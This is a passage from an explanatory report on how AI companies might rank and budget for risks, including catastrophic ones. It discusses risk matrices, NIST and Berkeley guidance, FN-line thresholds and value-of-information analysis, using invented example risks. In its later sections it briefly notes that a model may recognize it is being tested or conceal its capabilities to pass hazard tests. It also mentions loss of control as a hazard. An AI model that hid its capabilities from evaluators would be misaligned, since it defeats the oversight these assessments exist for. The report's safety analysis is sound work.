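Logarithmic scores are also easy to misread. D's 8.7 looks about 40% larger than A's 6.3, although D's expected loss is roughly 260 times as large. In a survey of professional ecologists that Sutherland and colleagues cite, 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for graphs with ordinary axes. A company can calculate with logarithms but should print the dollar amounts or the multiples next to the scores.

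### The case for keeping matrices

Defenders value matrices mainly for speed and communication. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* says that matrices give a quick view of the most significant issues and show senior managers the main risks without too much detail. The consultant Talbot (2018) argues that people can rate risks much more consistently when the risks are described precisely. "Espionage by competitors seeking sensitive information" is easier to rate than "information security". Precise descriptions would help with a full probability estimate as much as with a matrix.

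Talbot also considers matrices cost-effective for urgent or simple risks, such as injuries from lifting, and for teams with few resources. An AI company could reasonably use one to sort a hundred minor product faults in an afternoon. The argument is much weaker for risk D, where a ranking mistake could do far more damage than a few weeks of analysis would cost. Talbot also objects that critics test matrices by multiplying ranks, which makes the matrices bound to fail, and that critics ignore the later step in which managers evaluate the results. A careful manager might notice that the pandemic had come last, but only by using judgment that the score left out.

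Other specialists have doubts about risk matrices despite the method's popularity. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, attribute that popularity partly to apparent simplicity and transparency, but question how reliably matrices rank hazards in public leisure activities. Sutherland and colleagues list Duijm's *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (2015) among the theoretical critiques. Thomas and colleagues want oil companies to abandon matrices, but concede in a footnote that using one may be better than doing nothing, because any method that starts a discussion of risks will help.

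People disagree about whether a matrix improves that discussion. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute says that matrices distract from brainstorming and don't improve the judgment of a good team. It finds a matrix or a similar scoring method useful for only 1–5% of risk judgments. It bases these claims on more than 11,000 of its own hazard reviews, without a randomized comparison. Talbot acknowledges that there is little research on benefits such as prompting discussion.

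No published study appears to compare organizations' decisions with and without a matrix. Thomas and colleagues knew of no study showing that matrices improve risk-management decisions. Sutherland and colleagues came closest by giving some readers text instead of a matrix, but the text contained the same likelihood and impact ratings, so the experiment didn't test unaided judgment. No user experiment appears to cover AI risks either; the ones above used floods and climate forecasts. Researchers could fill both gaps by giving AI risk teams the same evidence and a fixed budget, assigning matrices to half the teams at random, and comparing how much expected loss each group's spending would prevent.

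## Putting catastrophic and irreversible harms on a separate list

Even a logarithmic score requires a likelihood, and for risk D the company has only a range whose ends differ by a factor of 500. It can avoid this problem by deciding how to handle a catastrophic risk before anyone estimates how likely it is. The company takes such risks out of the ordinary ranking and puts them on a separate list with its own rules. No standard sets out the whole procedure, so the version below is an illustration that combines published guidance with the impact scale and likelihood tests described earlier.

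### The procedure

1. Before rating likelihood, the team asks whether the worst plausible outcome of each risk would be catastrophic or permanent for society. "Catastrophic" here means level 5 or above on the eight-level scale, which starts at $1 billion. An outcome is plausible if the team can trace a complete path to it and can't rule out any step.
2. A risk that meets either condition goes on the separate list and gets no matrix score. Its entry names an owner, the evidence for each step and the date of the next review.
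3. The risk stays on the list even if nobody has measured its likelihood. The team enters a range or "not established", and a missing number is never a reason to remove the entry.
4. When a risk joins the list, the team writes down what evidence would move it back. Someone outside the product team later judges whether the evidence is good enough.

The team has to screen each risk by its worst plausible outcome, because a risk that typically does little harm can still cause a catastrophe. In the earlier hospital example, a failure at one hospital costs $1 million, but a shared flaw that causes failures at all 1,000 hospitals costs $1 billion. The team keeps the single failure in the ordinary ranking and puts the joint failure on the separate list.

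| Invented risk | Impact level | Permanence | Result of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, faulty advice | 2 | repairable | ordinary ranking |
| B, leaked conversations | 3 | permanent for individuals | ordinary ranking, marked irreversible |
| C, infrastructure attack | 5 | permanent for individuals | separate list |
| D, pandemic pathogen | 8 | permanent for society | separate list |

Risk B is hard to place because its harm is permanent but fairly small. A rule that covered every irreversible harm would list B, along with every risk that could kill one person or expose one secret, and the separate list might soon be longer than the ordinary one. The procedure therefore lists a smaller harm only if it is permanent for society. B stays in the ordinary ranking and keeps its mark there as a reminder that the company needs safeguards in place before the first leak.

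With C and D removed, the matrix still scores A at 20 and B at 15, although B's expected loss is about five times A's. The company should therefore rank the remaining risks by expected loss or logarithmic scores. Removing C and D does give the top impact category an upper limit, because every remaining loss is below $1 billion.

A company with reliable figures would gain little from the list, because D and C already have the two largest expected losses. The list matters when the figures are unreliable. At the low end of its range, D's likelihood is 0.001%, which makes its expected loss $10 million, equal to B's expected loss. A team that entered only that likelihood could reasonably spend everything on preventing leaks.

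### What would move a risk back

A harm can leave the separate list if evidence shows that it can't be as large as the team feared, or that a step leading to it is blocked. If grid operators installed equipment that limited any attack to one region and $300 million in damage, C would drop to level 4 and return to the ordinary ranking. For D, testers with full access to the model, including a version without safeguards, might find that it gives no group decisive help, though that finding would apply only to the model they tested. Another year without a pandemic would not be enough evidence to take D off the list.

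A risk could also come off the separate list if its likelihood is extremely low, but the company needs to set the threshold in advance. It could require an expected loss below $1.9 million, which is the expected loss from A, the smallest ordinary risk. D would then need a likelihood below about 1 in 530,000 a year, and even the company's lowest estimate is five times that. C's likelihood would have to fall from 1 in 50 to below about 1 in 2,600.

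A single argument that D is unlikely could hardly bring it below the threshold, because the argument might be wrong. If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and D has a likelihood of 0.1% if it is, the possibility of a flaw alone adds 1 in 100,000 to D's likelihood. With two such arguments whose flaws are independent, it adds only 1 in 10 million. The company should therefore require at least two independent arguments before it removes a catastrophic risk for being too unlikely.

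Removal should also be reversible, since later events could justify putting a risk back on the list. In the Berkeley Profile, Barrett and colleagues advise developers to decide ahead of time which events will trigger a new assessment, such as a safeguard that doesn't work as expected, a capability that arrives earlier than predicted or a near miss.

### From a 2022 proposal to the Berkeley Profile

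In a 2021 concept paper, before it had a framework, NIST wrote that organizations facing possible catastrophes should consider "the aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects of AI systems". It also wanted guidance that a wide range of organizations could act on. Barrett and colleagues assumed in 2022 that NIST lacked the resources to write detailed advice on catastrophic risks, so they drafted some themselves.

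They kept their proposals small and compatible with the risk systems that businesses already use. Where nobody could measure a probability, they wanted users at least to document their steps so that an auditor could check them. They mainly asked organizations to include catastrophic-risk factors in the scope of their assessments, and did not ask for a separate ranking. They also recommended that NIST later produce a profile for general-purpose AI.

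A larger Berkeley team published version 1.0 of such a profile in 2023. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) lists nine practices as a minimum for developers. These include identifying whether a model could have catastrophic impacts, setting thresholds for unacceptable risk, and tracking important risks that can't yet be measured. The team tried the guidance on four leading models of the time, GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They did this after the fact and from public information, so the trial couldn't show whether following the guidance would have changed a developer's priorities.

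Version 1.1 followed in January 2025. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, calls it the first annual update in *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, but no second update appears to have come out by early December 2026.

An overlapping team has since written a separate profile for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile, published in February 2026, grades agents from L0, under direct human control, to L5, where users only observe. Agents at the two highest levels need extra controls, such as emergency shutdown. The team also recommends detecting failures in real time, especially for agents that take "high-stakes, non-reversible actions". This applies the idea behind the separate list to individual actions, so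 an agent that can delete a company's backups needs closer supervision than one that drafts emails.

According to PPC Land's report on the agent profile, the risk from an agent can exceed the sum of the risks from its separate functions. A team that screens each tool alone could therefore miss a catastrophe that requires two tools together.

### How much the Profile prescribes

Under Map 5.1, Barrett and colleagues tell developers to consider the magnitude of potential impacts, "not just their likelihood". This rules out ranking by likelihood alone but doesn't specify how much weight magnitude should get. A company that multiplies a likelihood rank by an impact rank has considered both, so the five-by-five matrix that put D last would comply.

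The instruction under Measure 1.1 is firmer: "Do not ignore identified risks just because measurement would be difficult". Developers should revisit such risks, especially if the impact could be severe or catastrophic. Under Measure 3.2, Barrett and colleagues suggest keeping them in a risk register, a running record of the risks an organization has identified. For example, they want the register to include the possibility that training a model on human feedback has left hidden failures, even though developers can't yet reliably tell whether it has. This guidance is the Profile's best support for keeping D on a list while its likelihood is "not established".

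Map 1.5 covers the risks a developer will not accept. The Profile recommends that developers of frontier models consider a "margin of safety" between the worst plausible failures and the threshold for unacceptable risk, because these models may turn out to have unexpected properties. If a company's limit were $1 billion, for example, with a tenfold margin it would act on any scenario that could plausibly cost $100 million. The Profile doesn't give a size for the margin, and since developers are only asked to "consider" one, they are free to do without it.

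Another threshold in the same entry helps less with rare harms. Barrett and colleagues want policies that prevent risks with a "substantial probability" of catastrophic outcomes that the developer hasn't adequately mitigated. They don't define "substantial" with a number, so a company could argue that 1 in 2,000 a year falls short and leave D out.

Under the brief entry for Manage 1.2, the provision on prioritization, developers should use both impact and likelihood estimates "as appropriate" and should not ignore risks that are hard to assess. Barrett and colleagues quote the provision with "and" before "available resources", where NIST's Playbook has "or". With their wording, a company can't rank risks by likelihood or convenience alone.

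Manage 1.3 comes closest to a separate list. For each foreseeable use or misuse, the developer decides whether to forbid it, call it "high risk" or assign it to another category with its own rules. But the developer is classifying uses rather than harms, and one use can lead to harms of very different sizes. The entry also recommends some precautions that don't require a likelihood estimate. One is to increase training compute in steps, for example by no more than a factor of three each time, and to test the model after each step.

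| Step in the procedure | Nearest guidance in the Berkeley Profile | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Screen for catastrophic impact | Map 5.1, one of the minimum practices | recommended |
| Screen before rating likelihood | no order given | interpretation |
| Move risks to a separate list | categories for uses, Manage 1.3 | interpretation |
| Keep risks that nobody has measured | Measure 1.1 and 3.2 | recommended |
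| State what would move a risk back | events that trigger reassessment, Measure 3.1 | interpretation |

The Profile is voluntary, so even the steps it recommends are not mandatory. A company that adopts the separate list can cite the Profile in support of the list's aims, but should present the list as its own decision.

### NIST's sentence on catastrophic risks

One sentence in the AI RMF goes further than the Profile. In *Framing Risk*, NIST states that development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner" when a system presents unacceptable risk. Its three examples are serious harm that is about to happen, harm already under way, and cases where "catastrophic risks are present". The third example requires only that a risk exist, and NIST doesn't specify how likely the harm must be.

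Taken literally, the sentence would require the imaginary company to stop at once, because C and D are both present, and would probably require every developer of frontier models to stop too. But NIST doesn't define "catastrophic" in that chapter, and it lets work resume once the risks "can be sufficiently managed". It also leaves risk tolerance to the organization, and warns in the same passage that trying to eliminate risk entirely can waste scarce resources. A developer could accept the sentence, declare D tolerable and continue working. Barrett and colleagues read the sentence more strictly, as a strong suggestion to treat catastrophic risks as unacceptable.

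NIST changed the wording in its Generative AI Profile of July 2024. The last example in the passage that Barrett and colleagues quote is that "large-scale risks could occur". "Large-scale" covers more than "catastrophic", since fabricated images could reach millions of people without causing a catastrophe, and "could occur" makes it clearer that a possibility is enough. But instead of telling organizations to halt development or deployment, NIST suggests the milder step of reevaluating their risk tolerances and devising a plan to halt.

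Both versions support screening by impact without using a likelihood, but if a company continues its work, they don't help it decide what to do about C and D. The separate list is meant for that situation.

### Other fields that put consequence first

The US Department of Defense faced a similar problem with software. Under its system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers normally rate a hazard by severity and probability. They can't use historical data to estimate the probability that a single software function will fail, so they rate how much control the software has instead. The highest control category is for software that acts on its own with no time for anyone to intervene, while software that only informs an operator is in a lower one. Severity and control together determine how thoroughly engineers must analyze and test the code. If a team leaves out the work required for the most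 critical software, it has to record the risk as high.

This method would give a model that operates switches on a power grid more scrutiny than one that writes reports about the grid, without anyone having to estimate a failure rate. It is less useful for D, where the danger comes from what a person does with the model's answer. Its top severity category includes irreversible environmental damage, but it also starts at one death or $10 million. A frontier developer that used that threshold for its separate list would have to move B onto the list.

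Carmakers used to score each possible fault from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how likely tests are to miss it, and then multiply the three scores. In 2019, the US Automotive Industry Action Group and the German industry association VDA replaced the product with an "action priority", which engineers look up in a table that gives most weight to severity. For example, a fault that scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 8 for detection has a product of 160, so the old method ranked it below a fault that scores 5, 7 and 6, with a product of 210. The new table gives the more severe fault high priority and the other medium priority.

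This corrects reversals like the one that put A above D, but a very severe fault can still get low priority if it is rare and tests reliably catch it. Engineers can run those tests on a car part thousands of times, but an AI developer has much less reason to trust its tests for D, because a model may recognize that it is being tested.

The federal supervisor of national banks applied the same principle to AI in November 2026. Its guide for examiners suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may need closer control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The guide also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A separate list based on impact is compatible with this, because it would also include a catastrophic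 failure of an ordinary payment system.

Another proposal from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), calls for federal hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Under this policy document, which names no author, NIST, the national laboratories and several security and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards for each within six months. Federal examiners based inside the companies would then check the safeguards.

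These levels are based on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a site holds and what an uncontrolled release could do, so officials can assign one without estimating the chance of an accident. AI has no comparable quantity to measure, so examiners would have to infer a model's hazard from tests, which it might pass by concealing what it can do. The three proposed subjects also would not cover a flaw shared by a thousand hospitals, though the company's own screen would catch it.

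### Objections to separation

People can imagine a path from almost any risk to a catastrophe. For example, leaked conversations could expose a minister to blackmail, which could start a war. If such stories qualify, B belongs on the list, and so does nearly every other risk. The procedure requires a complete path in which no step can be ruled out, but that test is weak, and the war story might pass it.

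A stricter team would require some positive evidence for each step. For D, it could point to uplift studies and past attempts at biological attacks. For the war, it would have evidence that leaks and blackmail happen, but probably none that a leak of chatbot conversations could set off a war. However, asking for evidence brings likelihood back into the screen, as a rough yes-or-no judgment instead of a numerical estimate. The team can also still wrongly exclude a harm that nobody has studied. Defenders of the list can fairly claim only that this judgment takes less information than putting a number on D.

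The cut-off is also arbitrary. A risk that could cost $1 billion goes on the list while one that could cost $990 million doesn't, which gives a manager a reason to lower the estimate. Every boundary in a risk matrix has the same fault, but more depends on this one. The company can limit the damage by screening on the top of the impact range. It can also test how sensitive the list is to the cut-off. For the four invented risks, any cut-off above $50 million and up to $5 billion gives the same result. A real company would have risks inside that gap, and it could report how many would move on or off the list if the cut-off were ten times higher or lower. If half the list would change, it depends too much on the cut-off.

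Some critics fear that speculative harms will draw attention away from present ones. Faulty advice and leaked conversations harm people every year or every few years, while C and D may never happen. Barrett and colleagues reply that the two kinds of harm are connected, because harms to individuals can accumulate or occur together until they amount to a catastrophe, and catastrophes often fall hardest on disadvantaged people. NIST's sentence on halting development also lists both catastrophic risks and severe harms that are already occurring.

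Work on the separate list can also reduce ordinary harms when the two share a cause. Better security around a model, for example, might prevent both leaks and the theft that lets an attacker remove its safeguards. But a biosecurity test does nothing for customers who received bad advice. In cases like this the two lists compete for money, and catastrophic harms can draw too much away from ordinary ones unless the company limits how much the separate list can take.

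Separation can also hide connections between risks. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* warns that catastrophic risks may be intertwined with others, so an assessment of them in isolation may be incomplete. NIST likewise advises organizations to manage AI risks together with cybersecurity and privacy risks. The company can address this by keeping all its risks in one register and separating only the ranking. Each entry would list the risk's causes, so a security flaw behind B, C and D would appear under all three, and an engineer fixing it for B would know that it also matters for D.

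## Deciding what to treat first on the separate list, and what to spend

Risks C and D are on the separate list, but the company still has to decide which to treat first and how much to spend on each. It could start with the risk that has the highest expected loss. It could instead set a ceiling on likelihood that falls as impact rises, and start with the risk furthest above its ceiling. Or it could ignore likelihood and start with the worst plausible outcome.

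All of these rules put D first at the company's central estimates. They differ in how far D's likelihood would have to fall before C came first.

| Rule | Risk C | Risk D | When C would come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected loss | $100 million | $500 million | D's likelihood is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Furthest above a ceiling that keeps expected loss constant | 10 times the ceiling | 50 times | D's likelihood is below 1 in 10,000 |
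| Furthest above a ceiling that falls with the square of impact | 50 times the ceiling | 50,000 times | D's likelihood is below 1 in 2 million |
| Worst plausible outcome | $5 billion | $1 trillion | never, at these impacts |

### Ranking by expected loss or by worst outcome

The company needs a likelihood and an impact for every risk to rank them by expected loss, and the ranking is unreliable when either is badly wrong. C's expected loss falls inside D's range of $10 million to $5 billion, so two careful teams could disagree about which risk comes first. The rule also treats a rare disaster the same as a steady yearly cost with the same expected loss.

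TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, describes a correction for the second fault that Dutch advisers on flood defenses proposed. It adds three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths. The standard deviation measures how much yearly deaths vary around the average, so it is large for rare disasters. The same calculation in dollars gives about $2.2 billion for C and $68 billion for D. D stays first even at its low estimate, which gives $9.5 billion. The multiplier of three is a judgment about how much people dislike large disasters, and a company that used it would have to justify it.

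Ranking by worst outcome requires only an impact estimate, so a team can use it as soon as it adds a risk to the list. But the ranking misleads because it would put D first whether D's likelihood was one in a hundred or one in a trillion. Anyone could displace D by describing a plausible pandemic with ten times as many deaths. The rule is reasonable as a temporary order while the team estimates likelihoods, or for choosing between risks that are otherwise about equal.

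### Working out a likelihood ceiling

Suppose the company tolerates a 1% chance per year of a $1 billion loss. It can extend that tolerance to larger losses with a formula:

ceiling = 1% × ($1 billion / loss)^α

The exponent α sets how fast the ceiling falls as losses grow. If α is 1, a loss 1,000 times as large must be 1,000 times less likely, so the ceiling for $1 trillion is 0.001%. Every point on this line has an expected loss of $10 million. How far a risk is above the line is therefore its expected loss divided by $10 million, and ranking risks this way gives the same order as ranking them by expected loss. The ceiling only adds a level at which the company can stop.

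If α is 2, the ceiling for $1 trillion is one in 100 million, and the ceiling for C's $5 billion falls from 0.2% to 0.04%. TU Delft calls a line with α = 1 risk neutral and one with α = 2 risk averse. With α = 2, each death in a disaster that kills 100,000 people counts 1,000 times as much as each death in one that kills 100. Some extra weight is defensible, because a pandemic can overwhelm hospitals and leave a society unable to recover. But if the team has already included those effects in its impact figure, squaring the impact counts them twice.

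Any company would find it hard to show that it had met the steeper ceiling. In the earlier example, a possible flaw in the argument that D is unlikely added 1 in 100,000 to D's likelihood, 1,000 times the ceiling. The company would need three such arguments whose possible flaws were independent to get below the ceiling.

The ceiling rule requires the same inputs as expected loss, plus a tolerated starting point and a value for α. It misleads when a company chooses those two numbers to suit itself, or when managers treat distance above the ceiling as a reason to spend. The company may have no useful way to reduce a risk that is far above its ceiling.

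### Ceilings in industrial safety

Safety regulators draw these ceilings on FN diagrams, which plot the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. According to TU Delft, authorities have developed such lines for industrial sites in the Netherlands, dams in the United States and Canada, and chemical plants in Hong Kong and the UK.

The British limit comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace risks. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020) contains limits that Sandia National Laboratories recommended for trains carrying natural gas. Sandia would reject a risk if accidents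 killing N or more people happened more than 0.001/N times a year, and accept it if they happened less than 0.00001/N times a year. The Dutch line for industrial installations is 0.001/N², so the allowed frequency falls with the square of the death toll.

At $10 million per death, C's loss is equivalent to 500 deaths and D's to 100,000. The table extends each limit to those sizes.

| Upper limit | 500 deaths (C) | 100,000 deaths (D) |
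|---|---|---|
| HSE, extended with α = 1 | 1 in 50,000 a year | 1 in 10 million |
| Recommended for US rail | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Dutch industrial installations | 1 in 250 million | 1 in 10 trillion |
| The company's invented likelihoods | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2,000 |

C and D exceed every limit by a factor of at least 1,000. The company's 1% tolerance for a $1 billion loss is lenient, because that loss is equivalent to 100 deaths, for which HSE's limit would be 0.01%.

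The comparison is rough because regulators wrote these limits for a single site or rail route, and a frontier model can have users in every country. HSE warns that its figure applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam. HSE based the figure on a political decision, in which ministers judged the risk from the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames to be just tolerable after improvements.

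Other authorities have set very different ceilings. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. An AI developer could therefore find a precedent for almost any ceiling it wanted to set.

### The proposal for AI risk thresholds

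Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to define similar limits, called risk thresholds. In 2024, the leading companies had capability thresholds but apparently no limit on how much harm they would accept. A risk threshold could use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which would help a company divide safety resources consistently between C and D. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone could also do this. They see a separate benefit in setting the limit before anyone estimates the risk, because a company that has already built a model has strong reasons to find its risk acceptable.

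They recommend using the risk threshold mainly to choose capability thresholds. For risk D, the company could work backward from the ceiling of 0.001%. Its central estimate assumes that five groups try each year and that an attempt with decisive help has a 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. To stay within the ceiling, the model could give each group at most a 0.2% chance of decisive help, compared with 10% in the central estimate. By the rule of three, testers would need about 1,500 independent trials without a success to show that a model was below 0.2%, which is more than most uplift studies could include.

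Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeds a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. They also warn that thresholds create an incentive to estimate risks as low, and they think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set them. In April 2026, a review by Ziosi and colleagues still listed risk acceptance among the open problems in managing frontier AI risks.

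A company can also weaken a threshold by choosing what it covers. If the ceiling of 0.001% applied to each pathogen separately, the total for ten pathogens could reach 0.01%. US rocket-launch rules once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the total about the same. Sandia similarly advised the rail regulator to judge a whole route, because under a per-mile limit a long route could pass and a short one fail even if both had the same expected deaths. An AI developer could likewise apply one ceiling to all its models together.

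Even a well-drawn ceiling can give inconsistent results. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example with two engineering systems. On average, one has an accident every ten years that kills 10 people, and the other has an accident every hundred years that kills 100. Each is exactly at a limit of 1/N. Together they should be at a limit of 2/N, but they reach only 55% of it, because the test uses only the point where the combined curve comes closest to the line.

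The same would happen if C and D were each at the company's α = 1 ceiling. Judged together, they would reach only about half of a doubled ceiling, so the company could almost double both likelihoods and still pass. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) recommends minimizing average harm instead. A company can still use a ceiling to trigger a decision about whether to continue, where a rough limit is better than none, but it should not use one to divide its budget.

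### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Expected loss also has a problem when impact has no clear upper limit. Suppose a $1 billion loss has a 1% likelihood, and each loss ten times as large is only five times less likely. The expected loss then doubles at each step, from $10 million to $20 million to $40 million and so on, so the total depends almost entirely on the largest loss the team includes. A distribution like this has a heavy tail, meaning extreme losses stay likely enough to matter.

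The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that heavy tails can arise from ordinary uncertainty. Suppose changes in future living standards follow a bell curve of unknown width. Economists have to estimate the width from limited observations, and averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution with heavier tails than any single bell curve. An extra dollar also becomes more valuable as people become poorer. In Weitzman's model, its value rises faster than the probability of extreme poverty falls, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem.

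To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, which he tied to a number λ for how much society values avoiding its own destruction. If λ is 1,000, people would want 1% more consumption to accept an added risk of 1 in 100,000. With the degree of risk aversion he assumed, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability p of destruction is:

λp / (1 + λp)

With p = 0.5%, the share is 83% if λ = 1,000, as Weitzman reports, but 33% if λ = 100. Nobody knows which value of λ is right, and more data about ordinary years would not help. Weitzman concluded that a cost-benefit analysis can depend mainly on an assumption about the worst case.

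William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Weitzman accepted that it doesn't apply where prior knowledge limits the total damage. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. Even if Nordhaus is right, a company that caps its scale at $1 trillion should check whether its ranking would change if the cap were $10 trillion.

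As λ grows, the share given by the formula approaches 100% for any probability above zero. The same problem arises in Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to cause enormous harm unless you hand over your wallet. You are almost certain that the threat is a lie, but whatever tiny probability you give it, the stranger can name a harm large enough that handing over the wallet minimizes your expected loss. Critics of spending on speculative catastrophes likewise object that a rule based on expected loss would direct every resource to the most extreme story.

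One reply is to treat probabilities below some cutoff as zero, but Weitzman rejected this as arbitrary, and a team could get any catastrophe under the cutoff by splitting it into enough scenarios. A better reply is to find a claim less believable the more harm it describes. If a threat ten times as large is 100 times less likely, its expected loss is smaller. The company can also ask what its money would change. It can trace how a safeguard would interrupt a pathogen attack, but has no reason to think paying the stranger prevents anything.

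None of these replies fully solves the problem, since someone can always assert that the harm grows faster than the doubt. The objection is strongest against ranking by worst outcome, which ignores doubt. A ceiling that falls with the square of impact is also more vulnerable to it than expected loss is, because it gives extra weight to the largest claims.

Most of the probabilities that experts give for AI risks are far too large for the objection to apply. The median estimates in the biosecurity survey described earlier were 0.3% and 1.5% a year, and even the low estimate for D is 1 in 100,000. Regulators routinely act on smaller numbers. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation guidance that limits the probability of failures that prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. Weitzman named "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible disasters that might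 deserve their own analysis, although he considered climate change more pressing.

The objection is stronger against some arguments about small projects. A safeguard that cuts D's central estimate by 40% lowers the yearly probability of a pandemic by 1 in 5,000, which is an ordinary basis for spending. The case for a project that lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a trillion is much more like the stranger's threat if it depends on counting every person who might live in the future.

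### Spending according to the reduction bought

Even a good ranking of risks does not determine a budget. Cox argued that companies can't allocate resources effectively from the categories of a risk matrix. A category describes the size of a risk, whereas a budget should depend on how much of the risk each dollar removes. Suppose the company can buy one control for each of its invented risks, at the following yearly costs.

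| Control | Cost | Expected loss avoided | Avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve A's likelihood | $0.1 million | $0.95 million | 9.5 |
| Cut B's likelihood from 20% to 5% | $1 million | $7.5 million | 7.5 |
| Halve C's likelihood | $10 million | $50 million | 5 |
| Cut D's likelihood by 40% | $10 million | $200 million | 20 |

D's control gives the highest return, followed by A's, even though A has the smallest expected loss of the four. C's expected loss is more than 50 times A's, but its control ranks last because it is expensive for what it achieves. With $11.1 million to spend, a company following the five-by-five matrix would buy the controls for A, B and C and avoid about $58 million. If it chose the controls with the highest returns instead, it would buy those for D, A and B and avoid about $208 million.

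Returns change after each purchase. If the company could cut D by a further 40% for another $10 million, the second cut would avoid $120 million, or $12 per dollar spent, which is still better than A's control. A third cut at the same price would return $7.20 per dollar, slightly less than B's control. The company should therefore rank individual purchases instead of funding everything for D before anything for A.

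The result for D depends heavily on its likelihood. At the low estimate of 0.001%, the control costs $10 million and avoids $4 million in expected losses, or $0.40 per dollar spent. The company would then fund the other three controls and probably not this one. At the high estimate, the control avoids $200 in expected losses per dollar spent.

British safety practice would still support buying D's control. For risks between the acceptable and intolerable levels, companies must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document for inspectors of major hazard sites, mentions a suggested maximum cost of ten times the benefit for risks close to the intolerable limit. At the low estimate, D's control would cost 2.5 times its benefit, and D would be exactly at the company's α = 1 ceiling.

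The same guidance preferred expected deaths as its measure because research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight. However, HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice that judgments about gross disproportion should take account of many people dying at once. A company could likewise rank risks by unweighted expected loss but accept a lower return on controls against mass death. It would then have to state openly how much extra it would pay for those controls.

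### When to pay for a better estimate first

If D's control could return from 0.4 to 200, the company may do better to narrow that estimate before it buys anything. Suppose it has $10 million, enough for C's control or D's but not both. As in an earlier example, the company gives D's low estimate a 60% chance of being right, the central one 30% and the high one 10%. D's control would then avoid about $262 million in losses on average, so the company would choose it over C's control, which would avoid $50 million.

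Suppose a study could show which estimate is right. The company would still choose D's control if the central or high estimate were right, but if the low one were, it would switch to C's and avoid $50 million instead of $4 million. The low estimate has a 60% chance of being right, so the study is worth up to 60% of the $46 million difference, or $27.6 million. If the study cost $1 million, it would return almost $28 per dollar spent, slightly more than D's control at about $26.

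Real studies rarely settle a question. A study that detected the low case only half the time, and never raised a false alarm, would be worth half as much as one that did settle it. Delay matters even more, because each month without D's control costs about $22 million in expected losses. Waiting a few weeks could cancel out most of the study's first-year value. The company should start the control while the study runs, if it can cancel the spending later. Research should come first only when it is quick or the control is hard to reverse.

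A study has no value for the budget if its result could not change the decision. Judging a study's worth this way is called value-of-information analysis, and it is uncommon in practice. *The Pebble Remains in the Master's Hand* (Finkel and Gray, 2021) describes the method's potential in public health decisions as still untapped.

The people who produce the estimate should not have a stake in the result. Staff who work on D have a reason to favor a high likelihood, and a product manager a low one. Carpenter and colleagues, who propose combining catastrophe scenarios with insurers' estimates, see value in keeping the scenario writers independent of the people who assign probabilities. They also want scenarios to describe what could prevent the harm. That detail is as useful for budgeting as the likelihood, because the claim that a control cuts D by 40% is itself an estimate.

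### Controls that reduce several risks

Some controls are worth buying only because they reduce more than one risk. Suppose a $5 million security program would lower the likelihood of B by 30%, C by 20% and D by 10%. It would avoid expected losses of $3 million, $20 million and $50 million respectively, a total of $14.60 per dollar spent. A team responsible only for B would count $0.60 per dollar and reject the program. The team for C would count $4 per dollar, less than it gets from its own control.

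The company should therefore evaluate each control once, across the whole register, and add up its effects. It also has to allow for overlap between controls. If it has already bought D's control, D's remaining expected loss is $300 million, so the security program's return falls to 10.6. A control can also increase other risks. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens may stop a vaccine researcher as well as an attacker, and the company should subtract that harm from the filter's benefit.

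### Reserving part of the budget

If the estimates were reliable and the company counted everyone's losses equally, it would not need a separate budget for catastrophic risks, because it could buy the controls with the highest returns, whichever list they came from. In practice, managers receive complaints about A every week but may never see any sign of D.

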